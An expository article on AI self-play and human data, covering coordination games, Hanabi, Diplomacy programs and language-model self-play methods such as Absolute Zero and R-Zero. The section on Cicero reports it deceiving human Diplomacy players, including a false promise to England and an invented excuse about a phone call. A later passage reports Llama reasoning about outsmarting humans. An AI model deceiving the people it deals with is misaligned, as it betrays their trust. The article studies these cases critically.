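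Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver keeps either left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, since neither driver gains by changing alone. A program that learns by self-play will settle on one of them, depending on chance events early in training, and will then score 1 with a copy of itself. If two programs train separately, each is equally likely to settle on left or right, so they match half the time. Such pairs average 0.5, the same as if both programs chose at random.

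Keeping left is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it. More self-play can't improve the result, because each program already scores perfectly with itself. A program can't work out from the rules of the game which side people drive on, but it could learn this from a few recordings of human drivers. Human games turned out to be unnecessary in Go, but here human data contains information that self-play can't produce.

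### The ultimatum game

Self-play can also produce behavior that people refuse to go along with. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about money does better by accepting even a tiny share. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes the resulting equilibrium, in which the responder never refuses a positive offer. Two programs that learn this from each other will drift toward tiny offers.

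In the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing, people usually offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) cites an experiment in which people rejected offers of 10% about 90% of the time. At that rate, a program that offered people 10 out of 100 would keep about 9 on average. If it offered 45 and everyone accepted, it would keep 55.

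Self-play does not always end up this far from human behavior. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two programs learn the game from their rewards, and the programs settled into either fair or purely self-interested strategies. Fair strategies were common when the programs gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), offers began low and became fairer over time because fair offers were more likely to succeed. But these programs had no information about what people accept, so their training did not ensure that they would behave like people. Language models, which learn from human writing, come closer. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), the models offered an average of 41 out of 100.

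### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents trained by self-play as partners for people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared 20 points.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each of five kitchen layouts. They used half of the recordings to train a model to imitate a human player, then trained a program by trial and error with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained one program by self-play and others in a population that played together.

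Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of program. The program trained with the human model scored higher than the other two on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. The gap was wider when the partner was a second imitation model, trained on the other half of the recordings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the programs' habits.

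Those habits were often rigid. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only one. It would wait for its human partner to collect the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it played as if traffic went in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

The human model might have helped only because it behaved erratically and so exposed the program to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since training in a population should also make a program more robust, yet programs trained this way had similar problems. They conceded that self-play might work much better if a single program had to learn many different kitchens.

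### Hanabi and other-play

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five colored stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one color or one number. Good players also agree on extra meanings for certain hints, such as "play your newest card".

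Programs that learn Hanabi by self-play invent their own meanings for hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that one program used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", while a program from a separate training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, *other-play*, stops programs from relying on arbitrary labels. Hanabi's colors are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them without changing the game. In each training game, each player gets its own random relabeling, and one player's blue may be the other's red. A convention that blue means "discard" then fails, while one based on numbers can survive. If J is the score of two policies playing together and φ is a relabeling, self-play looks for the policy π that maximizes J(π, π), while other-play maximizes

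the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabelings φ.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Nine are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two strangers each pull a lever, and they score its value only if they choose the same one. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine. It scores 1 with a copy of itself, but only about 0.11 on average with a separately trained program. A program trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can identify without labels.

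The driving example has no option like that lever. Under random relabeling, the partner keeps left half the time whatever the program does, so every policy scores 0.5 on average. Other-play can avoid arbitrary conventions when there is a good alternative, but it can't identify which convention people have adopted.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi networks with each of four methods and paired them up. Two of the methods also trained the network to predict whether its own cards were safe to play or discard.

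| Training method | Score with itself | Score with other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Judged only by play with itself, self-play looks as good as other-play. The difference shows up only with unfamiliar partners.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play program did better on 15 of the 20 deals and tied on two. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with programs from other runs of the same method, so a high score with those partners does not guarantee a high score with people.

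Other-play has limits in Hanabi too. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, other-play programs scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with programs from other training runs, and 12.18 with a program that imitated people. Off-belief learning starts from a policy that uses no conventions and builds on it in stages. At every stage, it scored higher with the imitator than other-play did.

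### Diplomacy from scratch

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. If the game ends in a draw, each player's share of the points is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The points always add up to the same total, so the game is zero-sum. But with seven players, two can gain together at the expense of the rest, and the guarantee for two-player games does not apply.

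In Diplomacy, one player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Two allies may be able to attack with either one's unit while the other supports it, but the attack fails if they don't both choose the same arrangement. This is the same kind of problem as the driving example, and it comes up many times in a game. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to agree on a choice.

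In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was clearly superhuman in ordinary play, though like KataGo it had exploitable weaknesses, and a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time.

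The seven-player results were very different. Each game had one copy of one program and six of another, so an equal share was 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
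| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did badly among six copies of DORA, though it should have done well if DORA were simply a weak player. DORA also did badly among copies of SearchBot, as did two DORAs from separate training runs among copies of each other. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence that each run had found a different equilibrium. The program that started from human play improved greatly among human-like players, but did as badly among DORAs as the other programs did.

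Self-play from scratch can succeed in games with more than two players. It produced superhuman programs in six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

### A penalty for straying from human play

A program that starts from human games can still drift away from human conventions during self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept a human influence throughout training. They first trained an imitation policy τ on human games, which they call the *anchor policy*. Each player i then tries to maximize

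u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here u is the player's expected result when it follows πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The second part is the penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, the sum over all moves a of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)). The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and large when the program favors moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

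If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the probability that people play the move and u(a) is its value. Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6. With λ at 1, the program plays B 11% of the time, almost as people do. With λ at 0.1, it plays B 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01, it plays B practically always.

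The penalty also solves the driving problem. Suppose people keep right 95% of the time and λ is 0.1. Before the programs have learned anything about each other, both sides of the road look equally good, so the penalty alone determines their choice and each program keeps right 95% of the time. Keeping right then works much better than keeping left, and further training makes the programs do it almost always. The penalty changes the scores only slightly, but that is enough because it takes effect before the programs have settled on a convention. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty.

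The resulting Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, uses different values of λ for itself and for others. It predicts the other players' moves using a mixture of values, since some players may follow human habits closely while others play more for advantage. It picks its own move using a low value, so it can predict human behavior without copying human mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games.

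| Program | Average score | Elo rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are about 4 percentage points, and the researchers say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The advantage over DORA is much clearer. In a separate test among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while a program that started from human play but had no penalty scored 15% and DORA scored 13%. So most of the benefit came from keeping the human influence during self-play rather than from starting with it. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

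### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises aren't binding. A program trained from scratch would almost certainly not invent English. Meta's program Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), got its English from a language model trained on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

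Cicero uses the same kind of penalty to predict each player's moves from the board and the conversation. The anchor policy depends on the messages, so if England promises to withdraw, Cicero assigns a withdrawal a higher probability, unless England would gain too much by breaking its word. Cicero then chooses its own move and a desired move for its partner. The language model writes a message that fits this plan, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

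In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know during the games that it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

It is less clear how much Cicero's conversation contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. The best form of communication gained an estimated 0.2 supply centers, indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. This test probably understates the value of talking to people, since copies of the same program already share conventions. Cicero also won nearly all of two dozen games against people, including top players, but the researchers attribute this to its tactics.

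### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained the model that linked messages to moves on conversations in which players did not seem to be lying, and they had Cicero write messages that matched the move it was planning at the time. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could promise a move it was planning and later make a different one.

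In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) called Cicero an expert liar. They define deception by its pattern of effects, without assuming that a program has beliefs or intentions. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero made the promise after it had agreed to the invasion. In another game, Cicero was offline for ten minutes and said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

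These examples refute a stronger claim by one of Cicero's developers, that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. They don't show how often Cicero deceived people, because Park and colleagues picked them out of the game records. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this more systematically by comparing players' promises with their moves and having people mark their own lies. They found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than human players. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". People lied to Cicero more once they recognized it as a program.

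Both sides can be right, since a player can lie less than most Diplomacy players and still lie. The girlfriend message also shows a drawback of learning from human data. As Cicero learned to talk like a person, it also learned the excuses people make, and the checks on its planned moves did not apply to a claim about a phone call.

### Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Recording people is expensive, so many researchers have tried to use less human data when training programs to work with people. A common approach is to train the program with a varied set of artificial partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately generated partners with different conventions. In the ring-shaped *Overcooked* kitchen, people scored higher with the resulting program than with an expert human partner.

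Variety among training partners helps only if it includes what people do. In a version of *Overcooked* with tomatoes, onion soup takes fewer moves, so every partner produced by self-play makes onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that a program trained with such partners spoils the soup when it plays with a person who prefers tomatoes. The preference is reasonable, but nothing in the game's scoring would lead self-play to produce it.

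*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also finds that training with a wider range of partners often fails to prepare a program for new ones. Kang, Lee and colleagues block some of the game's situations during training, which forces partners to play less efficiently, and report better results with people. In *CooT* (2025), the program instead adapts to its partner during play.

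In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combined training on many kitchens, which Carroll and colleagues had suggested, with training alongside varied partners. When 73 people played with six programs, this combination did best. This suggests that the original failure came partly from narrow training and only partly from missing human data.

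Another option is to look for cues that people and programs share. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) rewards programs for directing their attention to the same prominent objects. Similarly, two strangers who must meet in a city might both choose its best-known landmark. This can work when something in the scene stands out, but it would not help a driver choose a side of the road.

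Language models start with many human conventions. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate how to divide a set of objects. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, then trained on the conversations with above-average scores. When the players shared a score, the model's average score with human partners rose from 4.6 to as much as 11.6 out of 19. When each player had its own score, the average rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10.

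The model already knew English, so it did not have to invent a language through self-play. Much of the gain came from following the rules and reaching valid agreements, and Liao and colleagues saw little sign of better negotiating tactics. In the strictly competitive version, where self-play has the strongest theoretical support, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but routinely failed to reach them with people.

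## Language models that set their own problems, with a machine to check the answers

A language model can also play against itself by writing problems as the *proposer* and trying to solve them as the *solver*. The solver usually tries each problem several times, and a program checks each answer. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, because the solver learns little from problems it always or never gets right.

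A program checks the model's answers, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. It can run code or verify a proof without a person working out the answer first, so the model can practice on many more tasks than people could write and mark.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system of this kind around short Python programs. Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1. The three types of task are then:

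- *deduction*: given the program and the input 3, predict the output (7)
- *abduction*: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it (3)
- *induction*: given examples such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 5 and a short description, write the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output, so the answer key is correct even if the model could not have worked it out. Python also runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. For induction, Python tests the solver's program on examples the solver has not seen, so a program that only lists the known answers fails.

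The researchers supplied one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model generated the other tasks. To keep the tasks varied, they gave the proposer some earlier ones each time and instructed it to write something different.

If s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. With 6 of 8 right, the reward is 0.25. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver rarely solves (one success in eight earns 0.875), although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and either role receives −1 for output in the wrong format. Both roles share one network, and training compares each reward with the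 average for the same role and type of task.

The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights. One version, Coder, had extra training on code. The table shows average scores on standard coding and math tests. It includes Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained on 57,000 existing math problems.

| Model | Coding | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
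| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| The same after Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The improvement in math is striking because all the training tasks were about code. The average of 50.4 was also the highest in the comparison, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, but Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary version of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from that version too, it scored 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Its self-made tasks were therefore nearly as useful as a good human collection, and its lead over human data came from starting with a model that was better at coding.

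Training the proposer made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, the ordinary version's average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the gain came from practicing on checked tasks, whether or not the proposer learned to adjust their difficulty.

They also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and noticed some disturbing passages in its written reasoning. One gave the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and argued that such systems still need human oversight. A few passages don't show that the model pursued this aim, or that self-play caused them, since the model could have picked up such phrases from its original training text. But because the checker tests only the answer, training does nothing to discourage such reasoning when the answer is right.

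### Games as practice for mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) returned to ordinary games, but used them to teach language models to reason. The games were noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. Each side received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

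The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests of math, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained much less, rising from 23.9 to 25.9.

Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits that are also useful in math. Another language model judged that, late in training, 72% of the game records and 71% of the math solutions worked through a problem case by case. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of the game records and 28% of the math solutions. These figures don't measure how much the habits contributed to the higher scores.

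The changing opponent also seems to have helped. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older version of itself stayed at 51 or 52%.

SPIRAL uses one model to play both sides of a game, but the two sides may have different chances of winning. It therefore subtracts each side's average result from that side's result in each game. If a win scores 1, and the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

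### Formal proof as the referee

Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) notes that a language model's reasoning in ordinary language is hard to verify. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, which is a stricter test than comparing answers with a list.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. A step in a proof corresponds to a move, a finished proof to a win, and Lean to the rules of the game. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues,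 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the full method.

AlphaProof relied on much more outside material than AlphaZero did. It started with a pretrained model and, Nature Asia reports, trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. It came closest to setting its own problems when it was stuck on a difficult one. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes how AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem and learned from them.

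By late 2026, machine-checked mathematics had gone far beyond Olympiad problems. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its agents took 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Both theorems already had human proofs. The projects show how much mathematics a proof checker can now verify, but they are not evidence that self-play gave the models their skill.

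### Writing whole environments

A task in Absolute Zero ends after one answer. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whose team included several of SPIRAL's researchers, had the proposer write complete environments that respond to each action. An environment might be a word-guessing game that gives feedback after every guess, or a simulated database that the solver must search and update. The environment's code determines the score.

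The proposer also writes a hint for each environment. Part of its reward is

average score with the hint − average score without it.

In one puzzle about audio settings, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. The difference is about 0 for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, and for an easy one, where the solver doesn't need it. This difference made up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% favored environments the solver won 40 to 60% of the time.

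SPADE raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight tests. The same model reached 53.0 when it trained on a fixed set of environments that people had designed. SPADE's average gain was 13.2 points on four sets of generated puzzles, which resemble its own games, but 2.9 points on the other four tests. Scores on two sets of competition math problems rose by only about a point each.

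The gains followed the same pattern when the proposer instead wrote environments for practicing with software tools. The score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on the test most similar to the training environments, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on the least similar.

Liu and colleagues found that the proposer needed human writing to keep producing varied environments. They estimated that 68% of its environments were effectively distinct when it was given passages from 15,000 math and science documents, compared with only 4% without them.

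### How much human data "zero data" includes

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers to the number of extra training problems. Absolute Zero started with a model already trained on a huge amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. Without that earlier training, the model could hardly have written a valid Python program at the start.

The text a model was trained on also affects the problems it sets. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models to write 1,000 tasks each without examples. The tasks differed markedly between models, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the models' original training. By their measure, DeepSeek-V4's tasks amounted to about 12 distinct kinds and GPT-5.5's to about 11. The best way of supplying existing tasks as examples raised the number to about 29.

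*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to using no human data. It started with two small networks that had random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language in which every string of symbols runs. The learner tries to predict each program's output, one byte at a time. In principle, the language can express any computation, but most of its programs produce nothing worth learning.

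Cowsik and colleagues rewarded programs whose output would move the learner's weights in the same direction as its recent training had. They did not simply reward outputs that were hard to predict, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and contain nothing to learn. Suppose the learner has two weights, and recent training has moved them by (2, 0). Leaving out a scaling factor, a program whose output would move them by (3, 0) scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6, while one that would move them by (0, 3) scores 0. A program whose output the learner already predicts perfectly would not move the weights at all, so it also scores 0.

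The generator was producing the Fibonacci numbers by round 512 of training, while the researchers found no examples of them in 164 million random programs. More importantly, the learner got better at predicting real text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Its error followed

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing and E is the level below which the error does not fall. A and α are constants, so each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining gap.

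This is good evidence that self-play can teach general patterns, such as copying and repetition, from nothing. But the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and training on human-designed artificial grammars worked better for text and code. Cowsik and colleagues also used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, though never to adjust the weights. They point out that such a model cannot learn facts about the world this way. For example, it could not learn who wrote *Hamlet* by running programs.

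### When the tasks stop teaching

A reliable checker does not guarantee steady progress. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play stalls when the model keeps producing tasks but they no longer contain anything new it can learn.

They define learnable information by asking for the best short description of the data. Let P be a model that predicts the data X. The best P is the one that minimizes

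(length of P) + (average number of bits needed to correct P's predictions of X).

The first part measures the structure a learner can pick up, and the second measures what still looks random. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 needs a very short P and no corrections, so there is little to learn. A series of coin tosses also has a short P, because there are no patterns to describe, but it needs a correction for nearly every toss. Useful training data lies between these, with a lot of structure that the learner can still find. A large model can find structure in data that a small model can only treat as random.

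Liu, Qi and colleagues estimated this quantity while running self-play in the style of Absolute Zero. It fluctuated sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks fell into a few patterns. The researchers recommend making the proposer and the checker improve along with the solver, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and having it look for outside material. SPADE's results with documents support the last suggestion. But the experiments were small, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable structure isn't always useful for the task at hand.

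*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes using a similar measure to decide when to stop training, by comparing each round with the previous one. Once the gains stop, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce its own output.

### Bugs unlike the ones people write

The tasks can also stay difficult and varied but become less like the ones people need help with. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put bugs into working Python programs and then fix them. A bug was valid if the program still ran but failed at least one of its tests. The model earned the full reward for proposing a bug if one, two or three of four repair attempts succeeded.

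These tests show whether a program is broken, but not whether a person would make that mistake. As training went on, the proposer's bugs became harder and the solver got better at fixing them, but the solver's success on bugs made by people rose at first and then fell.

To address this, Choi and colleagues *anchored* the training to 900 reference bugs. Some came from people, some from people editing a language model's faulty code, and the rest from language models' failed attempts at tasks. The proposer earned extra reward for bugs similar to these, and the solver practiced on some of them directly. This anchoring resembles the penalty that kept Diplomacy programs close to human play.

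The table gives the percentage of bugs that each model fixed in the main tests.

| Starting model | Bugs | Before training | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | From people | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | All four sources | 25.8 | 29.1 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | From people | 51.6 | 50.8 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | All four sources | 20.2 | 21.6 | 30.5 |

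The Qwen model still did better on human bugs after ordinary self-play than with no training, so its decline was from an earlier peak. Anchoring added only 1.3 points on those bugs, or fewer than two of the 127 test problems. It helped more on bugs from language models, and it also helped the DeepSeek model more on human bugs, where self-play alone had made that model slightly worse. The size of the Qwen model's decline is uncertain, because in another comparison in the paper it scored only 31.7% on human bugs after ordinary self-play.

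The human bugs were also somewhat artificial, because two people made them deliberately by changing correct programs. They may differ from the mistakes programmers make in their own work. Still, the experiment shows that training can drift away from its purpose even when the checker is right about every answer. Fixing this took little human data, since as few as 50 reference bugs improved the results.

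### New ability or better use of old ability

Much of what self-play has done for pretrained models seems to be drawing out ability they already had. Before self-play, SPIRAL's main model won 17.5% of its noughts and crosses games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than the 24.5% won by a player choosing moves at random. It had surely read the rules many times but was bad at using them. A version with ordinary instruction training averaged 57.6% across six games, close to SPIRAL's 59.5%, so self-play was not the only way to bring out this ability.

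Stronger models also gained more from Absolute Zero. Average scores rose by 5.7 points for a Coder model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and about 13 for one with 14 billion, compared with 3.2 for Llama. This fits the idea that self-play draws on abilities a model already has, although a stronger model might instead be better at learning new ones.

A more direct test gives each model several attempts at the same problem. If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the untrained model should catch up as both get more attempts. Choi and colleagues measured how often at least one repair worked, averaged over all four sources of bugs.

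| Model | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 37.3% | 43.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% | 41.5% | 48.3% |
| Anchored self-play | 36.1% | 50.7% | 57.2% |

With ten attempts, the untrained model did better than the anchored model did with one, so it could already make many of the repairs. But when both models had ten attempts, the anchored model's lead grew from 10.3 points to 13.4, which suggests that training added something. Ten attempts may be too few to settle the question, and the anchored model had also learned from the reference bugs. The model trained by self-play alone increased its lead over the untrained model only from 3.3 points to 4.5.

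Liu, Qi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for doubt. When one model writes the tasks, answers and feedback, they all come from information already in its weights, and rearranging that information creates no more of it. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out the model becoming more capable. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to find good ones. A checker also gives the model information that it could not reliably produce itself, such as the output of a complicated program.

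## Open-ended tasks where the model judges itself

In Absolute Zero, Python computed the right answer to every problem. No program can do this for most of what people ask of language models, such as writing an essay or giving advice, and even a newly written math problem comes without an answer key. Researchers have tried to extend self-play to such tasks by having the model judge its own answers.

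### Voting on the answer

The simplest substitute for an answer key is a vote. The solver answers the same question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied this to math. They started a proposer and a solver from the same model and had the solver answer each question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

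1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. A question on which five of ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which all ten agree earns 0. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven answers agreed. It earns 1 for giving the majority's answer and 0 for any other.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven math tests from 42.6 to 49.1. A model that went through R-Zero before training on problems with human answer keys also scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on those problems.

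*SeRL* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 500 math problems as examples. The model wrote more problems like them and used voting among its own answers in place of an answer key. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 47.6% to 48.6% after one round of training and 52.6% after three. The same model reached 49.7% after one round on 7,500 problems with correct answers. In the fairest comparison, which used those 7,500 problems for both methods, voting gave 49.8%, so the answer key had no measurable benefit.

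Voting works when a model's correct answers agree and its mistakes are scattered, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest. But Fang and colleagues point out that one round of training can at best make a single answer as reliable as the majority vote was before that round. Further progress requires the majority vote itself to keep improving, and on MATH-500 the majority vote of 16 answers did not. Voting therefore seems mainly to make a model more consistent at what it can already do.

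### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but in ten attempts the solver makes the same mistake six times and answers 14, while three attempts give 12 and one gives 9. R-Zero then records 14 as correct. Because six is between three and seven, the question enters the training set, and the proposer receives a reward of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 for writing it.

The solver now earns 1 for answering 14 and 0 for answering 12. Training compares each reward with the average, which is 0.6. The reward for 14 is above average, so that answer becomes more probable, and 12 becomes less probable. If the solver later gives the wrong answer, 14, in eight of ten attempts, its average reward will have risen to 0.8 even though it has become worse at the problem. R-Zero would then discard similar questions as too easy, and the solver would keep making the mistake.

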